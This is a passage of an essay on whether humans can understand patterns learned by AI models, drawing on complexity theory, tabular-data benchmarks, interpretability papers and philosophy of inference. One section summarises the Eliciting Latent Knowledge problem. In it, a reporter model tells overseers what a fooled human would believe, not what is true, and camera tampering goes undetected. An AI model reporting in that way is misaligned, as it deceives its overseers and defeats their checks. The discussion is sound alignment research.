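| 1,000,000 bits (a short book) | None | At most $2^{-48,575}$ |
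| 1,000 bits | Wrong on up to 10% of combinations | Less than $2^{-555,000}$ |

Rao reaches the same conclusion about random functions, for which any much simpler explanation must have substantial error.

### Why a learned rule must have structure

Nearly all of these rules look like a table filled in by tossing a coin for each row, and no model could learn such a table from limited data. The records of 10,000 patients would cover less than 1% of the combinations, and those rows would carry no information about the others. A model that predicts well for new combinations must therefore have found a rule with some structure.

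We can put a limit on how complicated the learned rule is. A training program run twice on the same records with the same starting weights produces the same model, so the program and the records together completely describe the model. Each record takes 21 bits, one for each cue and one for the outcome, so 10,000 records take 210,000 bits. However many parameters the model has, the shortest description of its rule can't be much longer than the program plus those 210,000 bits. Rules with descriptions this short are a tiny fraction of all possible rules, so what is true of nearly all rules may not be true of the ones models learn.

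But a structure that a machine can exploit may still be hard for a person to use. "Run this program on these records" describes the model completely, but a doctor could not learn from it why a patient is at risk. The weights for the eighty ketoacidosis cues would take up only about 560 bits even if each were a different two-digit number, yet nobody could keep them all in mind. Anyone can use a telephone directory, though it takes up millions of bits.

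Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of the mental effort needed to understand a function. These examples suggest it is a poor measure. The counting argument proves that some rules have no short description, but it can't show whether a person could follow a particular rule a model has learned.

### Notation, tools and training

What people can follow also changes as they acquire new concepts. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, gives the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The puzzle is whether dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Someone who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure. Every domino covers one dark and one light square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.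 Once this is pointed out, even a child can see why no arrangement works.

People in Königsberg wondered whether a walk could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed that it could not by counting the bridges to each district. Every district except the first and last needs an even number, because a walker who enters it must also leave by a different bridge, and all four districts had an odd number. This method works for any city and avoids a search through possible routes.

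Notation can affect how easily people notice a pattern. In ordinary numerals, a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is, and someone could notice this from a few examples. Roman numerals have no pattern for divisibility by 3 that is as easy to spot.

These cases are good evidence that a pattern can seem impossible to understand until somebody finds the right concept. But Asvin G. chose problems for which somebody had found one, so the cases can't show that every problem has one.

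A theorem that Rao includes also limits how much new notation can shorten descriptions. Switching languages changes the length of a rule's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the rule. That number is the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A new language therefore can't give most coin-toss tables short descriptions.

For people, though, the initial effort of learning a vocabulary matters a great deal. A student who spends years learning the vocabulary of a field can then follow statements that are short in that vocabulary. Chick sexers similarly spend years learning rare types. The relevant limit is therefore what people can learn over a career, or what a profession can learn together, which is far more than one person can hold in mind at once but still finite.

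### When simple models do as well

Whether a regularity loses accuracy when shortened depends on the particular pattern, so evidence about real data matters. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that very simple models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, like hospital records. Outcomes are noisy if two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

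Rudin starts from the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes how noise contributes to this effect. Noise makes it easier for a model to fit accidents in its training data, so complicated models do worse on new cases. Developers respond by choosing a simpler kind of model, and a larger share of the models of that kind perform about equally well. With so many models nearly tied, a still simpler model is likely to closely approximate at least one of them.

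Rudin's team worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from data that included dispatchers' typed notes and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables. Power engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data.

Rudin's "simple" models include both those with a fixed weight for each variable and *generalised additive models*, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results. The predicted risk of reoffending, for example, can fall with age and then level off. People can look at each curve separately.

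Some recent evidence supports Rudin's view. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable. The network matched XGBoost, a leading method that combines many small decision trees, on two data sets and did slightly worse on four.

*TabArena* (2025), a larger comparison, is less favourable. It ranks methods for tabular data by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The readable method in the ranking, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), is a generalised additive model that can also include pairs of variables. All three methods below had tuned settings and combined several versions of the model.

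| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, many combined decision trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 Elo points means an expected win rate of 91%. By the same formula, LightGBM's lead of 240 points means it should beat EBM on about 80% of data sets. But Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. If EBM had an AUROC of 0.80, and error means the shortfall from 1.0, a 14.4% lower error would give an AUROC of about 0.83. Whether that improvement justifies using a model people can't read depends on the decision.

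The gap has probably grown since. In 2025, CatBoost, another method that combines decision trees, was almost 200 points ahead of EBM. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a November 2026 ranking in which CatBoost had an Elo of 1169 and the top model, Kumo-Tabular, had 1957. Ratings from the two years aren't directly comparable because they depend on which methods compete, but a lead of nearly 800 points within one ranking is very large.

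This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's statement that complex neural networks can't make noticeable progress on many noisy problems. It doesn't refute her main claim, because the benchmark averages over problems with different amounts of noise. Her argument also depends on how much data there is. Ten thousand noisy records may be too few to tell a complicated rule from a simple one, but ten million might be enough.

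*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many variables, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small data sets. For example, patients might recover if they take exactly one of two drugs. An additive model without a term for the pair can then do no better than predict a 50% chance of recovery for everyone. Yet the rule takes one line to state, so a pattern that one kind of readable model cannot capture may be easy to express in another.

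Rudin now exempts images and language from the argument. They are not noisy in this sense, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and she says that very complex networks dominate both fields. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier survey she co-wrote, went further and held that interpretable models could solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. Her narrower claim is easier to defend, and it leaves images and language as the most likely places to find patterns that are hard to shorten.

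### Explanations that leave things out

Scientists often accept explanations that lose some accuracy, contrary to the remaining premise, that a faithful explanation must keep all of it. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the positions of its molecules and the forces between them. It is slightly wrong for every real gas, but it still explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

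Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be a shorter description of the same function. The theorem doesn't show how many inputs they differ on or whether those inputs matter to anyone.

An explanation of a gas's pressure can leave out details that hardly affect the pressure. This works less well for the eighty cues, because an explanation that names only five omits most of the evidence. A doctor could still say that many weak signs, each slightly more common in patients with the condition, add up to a high risk. That explanation accurately describes how the model works, but nobody could use it to reproduce the model's prediction.

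Another option is to explain one decision instead of the whole rule. Rao shows that such local explanations can be much simpler and still accurate where they apply. For example, a doctor might learn that three of a patient's cues guarantee a "yes" whatever the other seventeen are.

A guarantee that some cues settle the answer, whatever the other cues are, also requires structure. Suppose a table has twenty yes-or-no cues and a coin toss set the answer in each row. If three cues are free to vary, all eight resulting rows must have the same answer. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three, and each works with probability 1/128, so about nine should work for a typical patient. With four free cues, sixteen rows must agree, and the expected number of choices that work falls to about 0.15. A guarantee for a typical patient would therefore have to list seventeen of the twenty cues, which simplifies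 very little.

The pessimist's argument is therefore sound for complete and exact explanations of arbitrary rules. But it doesn't show that a partial explanation would be useless, and it gives no example of a pattern in a working model that people could never follow. The concepts that researchers discarded from AlphaZero aren't examples either, because the test they failed was on neural networks, not people. An example would also be hard to confirm. No program can compute the length of the shortest description for every pattern, so people who have searched for a short description without success may have missed it.

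### Claims that networks use symbolic patterns

Two papers from 2026 suggest that networks have more readable structure than is apparent from their weights. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) explain a network's output on one input by hiding parts of that input and then fitting a sum of AND terms and OR terms. An AND term adds its effect only if every part in a certain group is visible, and an OR term adds its effect if at least one part is. In the sentence "the clinic is not open", an AND term for "not" and "open" would add its effect only when both words are visible.

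With ten parts, there are 1,024 ways to choose which to hide and about 2,000 possible terms. Across the image, language and 3D-shape models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the average number of terms with a noticeable effect ranged from 10 to 79. The 100 largest terms reproduced the networks' outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of important terms under two conditions. The average output must rise as more parts become visible, and it must change smoothly. A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two parts is visible, and 0 otherwise, breaks the first condition, because its average output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Both conditions held for most of the inputs they tested.

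The result is impressive, but the explanations cover much less than the whole network. For images, the researchers divided an early layer's representation into 25 blocks and chose the ten most active, while the other fifteen stayed visible throughout. Each explanation applies to one picture and shows how its blocks combine, but not what the network detects inside a block. At the upper end of the range, 79 terms are about as hard to keep in mind as the eighty cues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns "may differ from human intuition" and that their explanation isn't fully equivalent to the network's true function.

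Their evidence that simple patterns generalise better may matter more. They trained two copies of an image network on different halves of a data set. For single parts of an image, more than 70% of the effect in one copy also appeared in the other, compared with about 33% for combinations of six parts. In that network, the more complicated patterns were more often accidents of the training data. But a third is still substantial, so some complicated patterns may be real.

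McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, look inside the network instead. They propose that its internal representation encodes *fillers*, such as words, and *roles*, such as subject or object. If $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the lists of numbers for a filler and its role, the representation is approximately

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

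Here $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which keeps "cats chase dogs" distinct from "dogs chase cats". $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to small networks and seven language models, then replaced the original representation with its output. The networks' behaviour changed little. They could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is good evidence that the models use the structure and don't merely contain it.

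But McCoy and colleagues studied arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, for which people already had symbolic descriptions. The equation also accounts only for how a network represents its input, and the network's own later layers still turn that representation into an answer. Success in these domains doesn't show that a model of retinas or proteins has parts and roles that anyone would recognise. A symbolic description can also be too large to understand, such as a table with a million yes-or-no entries.

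### Asking for answers instead of reasons

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, have considered what to do if a model's concepts don't match ours. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. To forecast that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form.

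People wouldn't have to follow the predictor's calculations if they could get a true answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, which answers such questions using the predictor's internal representation. People could then understand an answer even if it rested on a pattern they couldn't comprehend.

Two very different reporters would give the same answers in training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe. People can label only the cases they can judge correctly, and the two reporters agree on those cases. They differ in the cases where the answer matters, when the camera would fool a person.

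Translation is easy if the AI system's concepts correspond closely to people's. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the reporter can find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the room. An earlier post by Christiano, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives a harder case. People think of rigid objects, so they can ask how many are in a bag. An AI system might model small parts that shift continuously between being separate and belonging to a whole, so it would be unclear what number to give.

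Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which some of a model's thinking is alien and "may not have short explanations". Rewarding simpler reporters might not help. As the predictor grows, a direct translator may need more and more rules, while a human simulator only has to imitate a person. At some point the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter, becomes the simpler of the two.

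One objection is that this is a worst case that may not happen. Christiano and colleagues accept that models may mostly use the same concepts as people, and evidence from McCoy and colleagues makes that somewhat more plausible for language. Another objection applies to any solution that relies on training. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant asks where a reporter would get information about human values if its training data contained only answers to objective questions. The same participant notes that people seem to learn some concepts reliably from very few examples, so a small data set might still be enough.

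### Searching for instructions people can use

Beth Barnes describes a more ambitious proposal, based on work with Christiano, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Developers would search for a text that lets people make the predictions themselves, instead of training a model and then trying to explain it.

Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is on snow. A network might learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", then fail on a husky on grass. Developers would instead look for the instructions $z$ that maximise

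$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how well someone following them would predict each label $y_i$ from its photograph $x_i$. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and the rule about white pixels fit the labels equally well, but people find the description more plausible, so it scores higher. People then use it to label new photographs. Because they couldn't rate every possible text or label every photograph, models would learn to imitate their judgments.

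The method could still accept a strange pattern if the evidence were strong enough. Suppose people consider a strange rule a million times less plausible than an ordinary one, but each observed label is 1.05 times as probable under the strange rule. After 284 examples, the strange rule would have the higher score.

The main objection to searching for the best text is that the pattern may not fit in any usable text. Barnes acknowledges that some knowledge may not fit into words with reasonable efficiency, and that writing down everything a vision model has learned would take an extremely long text. Pictures could help convey what a model has learned about dogs, but it is much less clear what would help people understand protein folding.

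Barnes also considers replacing the text with a network whose parts carry written labels. A blind person could hardly classify dogs from instructions about individual pixels, but could do so with detectors labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat". People would then understand how the detectors combine without understanding how each one works. But the labels would have to be right. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do equally well on the original photographs, so to discover the mistake, people would have to notice that ears and fur had no effect on it.

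### Whether different minds reach the same concepts

These proposals would be much easier to carry out if people and machines tended to form the same concepts anyway. John Wentworth proposed in 2021 that they do. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the idea into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system.
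- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. If most patterns are like this, a short and accurate description usually exists.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one mind can be sure of translating its concept into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a concept that accounts for everything the observations have in common. Alice's concept $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

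$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The first means that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The second means that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. For example, when a gas has settled to an even temperature, that temperature can serve as $\Lambda$ for two distant parts of the gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in either part, and once that reading is known, the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other.

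Bob's concept must contain everything the two observations share. If Alice can work out her concept from either observation alone, it is part of what the observations share, so Bob's concept determines it. The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his concept, so if Alice's concept must follow from his whatever he chooses, it must follow from each observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that when the conditions hold approximately, the guarantee does too.

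Natural latents don't always exist, and patterns made of many weak cues may often lack them. If we divide the example's eighty cues into two groups of forty, the groups are independent once we know whether the patient has ketoacidosis, so the first condition holds. But forty cues raise the chance of ketoacidosis from 10% to only 44%, so neither group is enough to establish whether the patient has it, and the second condition fails. A model that learned from these cues might still have a concept of ketoacidosis, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

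Critics also question why minds sometimes share concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the systems that learn them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, comparing concepts to animal body shapes. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both had to swim fast and efficiently, but squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, took very different forms.

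Adversarial examples support the comparison, since they fool image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. Changes that fooled these classifiers made more sense to people. For example, the change that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and added spikes. The human-like concept therefore depended on both how the researchers built the classifier and what elephants are like.

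Agreement on familiar subjects is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and image classifiers often learn from categories that people chose, so there is reason to expect both to end up with human concepts. There is much less reason to expect this of models of DNA or particle collisions. Pleiades, which learned from DNA, is a small piece of evidence in Wentworth's favour, because the features behind its Alzheimer's predictions closely tracked fragment length, which biologists already measured.

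## What it means to understand the reasoning

Whether people can understand a pattern depends partly on what counts as understanding it. Someone who asks to understand the reasoning behind an AI decision may want any of six things.

| What the person wants to understand | What they could then do |
|---|---|
| The output | Work out what the model would output for a new case |
| The dependence on the input | Identify which changes to the input would alter the output |
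| The mechanism | Describe the steps by which the model computes the output |
| The concept | Apply the idea the model learned to new cases |
| The phenomenon | Explain why the thing the model predicts happens |
| The support | See why the grounds make the conclusion true or likely |

People often have some of these without the others.

### Predicting a model without understanding the world

Under a strict standard called simulatability, a person understands a model's output only if they can step through every calculation in a reasonable time (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). Even this standard is ambiguous, because a model may be much larger than the calculation for any one case. A medical decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endings, but each patient passes through only twenty questions. A doctor could follow the decision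 for any patient and still be unable to survey the whole tree.

Lipton also warns against reading a model's weights as facts about the world. When a model predicts the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People with these risks may be more likely to get vaccinated, so a model that leaves them out can make the vaccine look harmful. Someone who read the weight correctly would know how vaccination changes the model's prediction but could still be badly wrong about how it affects the risk of flu.

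A formula for earthquake aftershocks shows how far apart the two kinds of understanding can be. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, estimate whether a block of ground will have aftershocks from two measurements in metres. One is the block's distance $r$ from the rupture, and the other is the average slip $d$, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other. The natural logarithm of the odds is

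$$10.18-2.32\log_{10} r+1.16\log_{10} d$$

The odds of an aftershock fall about tenfold when the distance is ten times greater and double when the slip is four times greater. Anyone with a calculator can use the formula to predict the output, work out the effect of a change and describe every step. But the formula doesn't explain why aftershocks happen. Seismologists have published papers that directly disagree about whether the drop with distance shows that passing seismic waves trigger aftershocks.

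Predicting an output doesn't reveal the mechanism either. Sullivan gives the example of two programs that compute factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One keeps a running product, while the other writes out the whole chain of multiplications and then works back through it. Both give the same answer for every number, so someone who knows what a factorial is can predict either program's output perfectly without knowing which one is running.

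Philosophers usually expect more from a person who claims to understand why something happens. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* lists six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills requires. The person must be able to follow someone else's explanation and restate it in their own words. They must also be able to reason from cause to effect and from effect to cause, and do both again when the facts are slightly different.

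A doctor who understands ketoacidosis knows that a lack of insulin causes it, and can infer that giving insulin should help. A student who had only memorised its three diagnostic criteria might diagnose it just as accurately but be unable to infer anything about treatment.

Seeing why the grounds support a conclusion is also different from knowing why the conclusion is true. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole casts a shadow 10 metres long on level ground, the flagpole must be 10 metres tall. Anyone who knows some geometry can see why. But the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. That depends on whoever put it up. Conversely, a doctor may know exactly how ketoacidosis develops but have no grounds for thinking a particular patient has it.

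### Whether a classifier reasons at all

Asking for a model's reasoning assumes that the model reasons. Under the philosopher Paul Boghossian's theory of inference, machines do not reason. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. According to his *Taking Condition*, a thinker who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that.

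The condition separates inference from association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a gloomy person who thinks of the suffering in the world whenever they think "I am having so much fun". The first thought leads to the second because of what it is about. But the person doesn't treat having fun as evidence of suffering, so they haven't inferred anything.

According to the argument, a classifier has no reasons for its output, because reasoning requires taking some premises to support a conclusion. A classifier multiplies and adds numbers, and nothing in it amounts to taking one number as support for another. A late refill may have raised a patient's estimated risk, as a worn bearing causes a noise, but it wasn't the classifier's reason for the estimate. On this view, we can describe the causes of the output, but there is no reasoning to explain.

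The Taking Condition faces an old regress problem. If taking the premises to support the conclusion were a belief from which the thinker had to infer the conclusion, that inference would need another taking, and so on without end. Boghossian replies that in basic cases people simply see that the premises support the conclusion, and that a general state can guide someone without further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left doesn't have to deduce what to do each time.

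Most everyday inferences are too quick to involve conscious thought about whether the premises support the conclusion, so Boghossian argues that the thinker often takes them to support it tacitly. Similarly, an experienced phone user still follows the rules for unlocking the phone while thinking about something else.

This reply makes it harder to exclude machines, because if a state can play its role in reasoning unnoticed, there must be some further reason why nothing in a machine could play that role. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that a thinker implicitly takes premises to support a conclusion when rules built into the cognitive system guide the step from one thought to the next. Their account covers only "discursive" representations, which have parts that combine roughly as words do. A network that classifies images of retinas probably wouldn't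 qualify. Language models are better candidates because they seem to encode words together with their roles.

Other philosophers, including Wright (2012), reject the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference, and that a theory of inference doesn't need it. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, would start instead from the fact that nobody can sensibly draw an inference while judging it to be bad. If these critics are right, the quickest argument against machine reasoning fails. But they would still need another way to tell inference from association, and a classifier might fail that test too.

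Boghossian excludes machines because people don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though they may hold the designers or users responsible. He excludes animals because he thinks they lack control. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines new information with old. Boghossian doesn't, because he doubts the bird could have done otherwise.

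He does include children, partly because adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. But people also tell language models this, and the models sometimes change their answers. Whether to hold a system responsible is partly a moral and legal choice, and it would be odd if a change in the law could turn the same calculation into an inference.

Human perception is a more serious problem for the claim that only causes remain. In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz described vision as a series of unconscious inferences by which the brain works out a three-dimensional scene. Boghossian excludes these as well, because people have no rational control over them, though he notes that Susanna Siegel disagrees. A radiologist may spot a tumour at a glance through this kind of process. Lipton points out that people have none of the forms of transparency that researchers look for in models. If a classifier's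 output has only causes, the same may be true of the radiologist's first impression.

The radiologist can then question the impression, compare it with an older scan and decide whether to keep it. Mark Richard thinks this is why people are responsible for their quick inferences. Boghossian replies that the check is explicit reasoning, so it can't show that people can reason without taking one thing to support another. A doctor can check a classifier's output in the same way. Suppose the doctor knows that 85 of every 100 patients the model flags turn out to have ketoacidosis, and orders a blood test for that reason. The doctor takes the flag to support a conclusion, so there is reasoning to understand even if none of it happens in the model.

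Boghossian also distinguishes an inference, which is a movement of thought, from an argument, which is a set of premises and a conclusion. An argument can be good even if no one has thought of it. The eighty weak cues support an estimate of 85% even if nothing in the model takes them to support it. So although a classifier may well not reason, people can still ask whether the facts it responds to are good evidence for its output, as well as what caused that output.

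### Whether opacity blocks understanding of the world

Scientists often care less about a model's reasoning than about the phenomenon it predicts. Sullivan argues that they can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing much about how the model works. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, gives the same insight on a checkerboard, on a Go board or in any programming language, and nobody has to follow a particular coin's moves to get it.

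Until researchers had evidence about real neighbourhoods, the model gave only what philosophers call a *how-possibly explanation*, which identifies something that could produce segregation. Sullivan thinks that most neural networks also give only how-possibly explanations, because of link uncertainty rather than opacity.

To support this, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

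| What the network predicts | What it predicts from | Existing evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Photographs of moles | Extensive, because doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
| Future illnesses | Hospital records | Partial |
| Sexual orientation | Photographs from dating websites | Very little |

Deep Patient, the network that predicts future illnesses, was more accurate than rival models but did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that the number of diabetes tests was of little use for prediction because doctors often screen for the disease at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the diseases themselves.

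The network for sexual orientation reached an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five photographs of each person. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, treated this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and the face. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which those hormones don't explain. Sullivan concludes that people can learn a good deal about skin cancer from the first network and very little about the origins of sexual orientation from the third, although both are equally opaque.

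Critics have pointed out that this argument compares three equally opaque models, so it can show that the link matters but not that opacity is irrelevant. To test the effect of opacity, Sullivan would have to compare a readable model with an opaque one while keeping the evidence for the link the same.

They also reject the comparison with factorials. A scientist can ignore how a program computes a factorial because everyone knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a comparable description of what a neural network computes. Even a network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{236}$, and people can list the right answers for only a tiny fraction of them.

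The strongest criticism is that the two problems can't be separated. To find evidence that a network's features matter in the world, researchers first have to know which features it uses, and that is a fact about the network. Sullivan's own example supports the critics, because the case against the hormone theory depends on knowing that the network used grooming.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan (2022) accepts that knowing which features matter can help to reduce link uncertainty. She adds that researchers can often find this out from outside the model, by checking whether different models or methods of interpretation agree. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of a network people need to understand, which probably depends on their purpose. The network for moles was trained mainly on pictures of white skin, so a doctor who uses it needs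 to know which skin tones it works for, but may need to know little more. A biologist who wants to know why some moles become cancerous needs to understand far more.

Beisbart takes up the biologist's question and asks when a network's prediction can help a person understand why something happens. There must be an explanation that is correct in the main respects, and the person must accept it, be justified in accepting it and be able to reason with it.

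Weather forecasting shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Weyn and colleagues combined the forecasts of 32 networks that predicted four variables worldwide, including the temperature two metres above the ground. The results were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers had used almost no knowledge of how weather works. Later networks have outperformed conventional models. A network's weights may encode something equivalent to an explanation of a cold night, but meteorologists typically don't know whether such an explanation is there, so they can't accept it, reason with it or justify it.

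Beisbart accepts that networks can help, since scientists can study a network thoroughly and use what they learn to build their own explanation. This seems the right way to settle much of the dispute, because Sullivan's examples mostly show networks giving scientists hypotheses to test, which is less than explaining something.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks Sullivan's account overstates how much machine-learning models in science explain. The account relies on the view, from Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?*, that they are highly idealised toy models, like Schelling's. Jensen thinks they are closer to *phenomenological models*, which describe regularities in data without giving the mechanism. Omori's law in seismology, for example, describes how aftershocks become rarer with time, but not why.

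Schelling began his model with a mechanism but had no data showing that it operated in real cities. A network is built from data, so it already has an empirical connection to the world, but nobody knows what causes the relationships it has found. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and argues that it is the real obstacle to understanding.

Her term fits the late refill better than Sullivan's because the hospital may be certain that late refills go with ketoacidosis and still not know why. More data of the same kind might not help. McCormick (2026) argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that many incompatible mechanisms typically produce essentially the same relationships in observed data. If so, neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism.

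### Using an opaque model to find an idea

An unexplained model can still lead people to something they understand. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on a traditional distinction between how scientists discover an idea and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody has to justify the dream if experiments confirm the idea. Duede argues that opacity matters when people treat a network's output as the finding, but not when they use it to decide what to investigate.

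His best example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities, such as the volume of the space around it, and with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds of quantity were connected but didn't know how. Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there probably was a connection.

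The researchers then measured how sensitive the network was to each input and found that three mattered most. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, revised it and proved that, for some constant $c$ and every knot $K$ of a type called hyperbolic,

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

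Here $\sigma$ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. The slope is therefore close to twice the signature unless the volume is large or the space is very narrow somewhere.

The proof doesn't mention the network, so doubts about the network can't weaken it. Duede argues that the researchers didn't have to look inside the network to find the three inputs, because they could have tried different combinations of inputs and compared the results, which would only have taken longer. Sensitivity measures can also mislead, but a misleading one would have wasted the mathematicians' time without leading them to believe something false, because they would have had no proof.

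Duede's other example is much weaker. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the classical measure of stress in the rock. They then found that a few other measures of stress could explain most of what the network was doing. Duede presents these as measures that geophysicists hadn't considered relevant until the network led to them.

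But as Mignan and Broccardo point out, some of the same researchers had already tested these measures in 2017, without a network, and scored about 0.85. Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's performance with one measure of stress and two parameters, compared with the network's 13,451. Their formula using distance and slip scored slightly higher, at 0.86. All these models raise many false alarms. At the usual threshold, only 5.4% of the blocks that the network or the formula flagged had aftershocks.

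This shows that people can credit an opaque model with a discovery it didn't make. Comparing the network with a very simple model would have exposed the mistake. The mistake doesn't undermine Duede's distinction, since the justification for a theory can be independent of its origin.

The distinction is also less useful for individual decisions. A mathematician can wait for a proof before believing a conjecture, but a doctor often has to treat the model's estimate as the finding because the patient needs a decision that day.

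### The six kinds of understanding in three cases

People end up with a different mixture of the six in each of three cases: the Alzheimer's proxy, the grandmasters' study of AlphaZero's moves, and a recent proof by an AI system. The table's entries for the proof describe someone who knows only that a computer has checked it.

| Understanding of | Researcher with the Alzheimer's proxy | Grandmaster who now finds the move | Person who knows only that the proof passed |
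|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes | More often than before | No |
| Dependence on the input | Yes | In some positions | Very little |
| Mechanism | Of the proxy only | No | No |
| Concept | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Phenomenon | No | In part | No |
| Support | Statistical only | If the player can see what follows | One step at a time |

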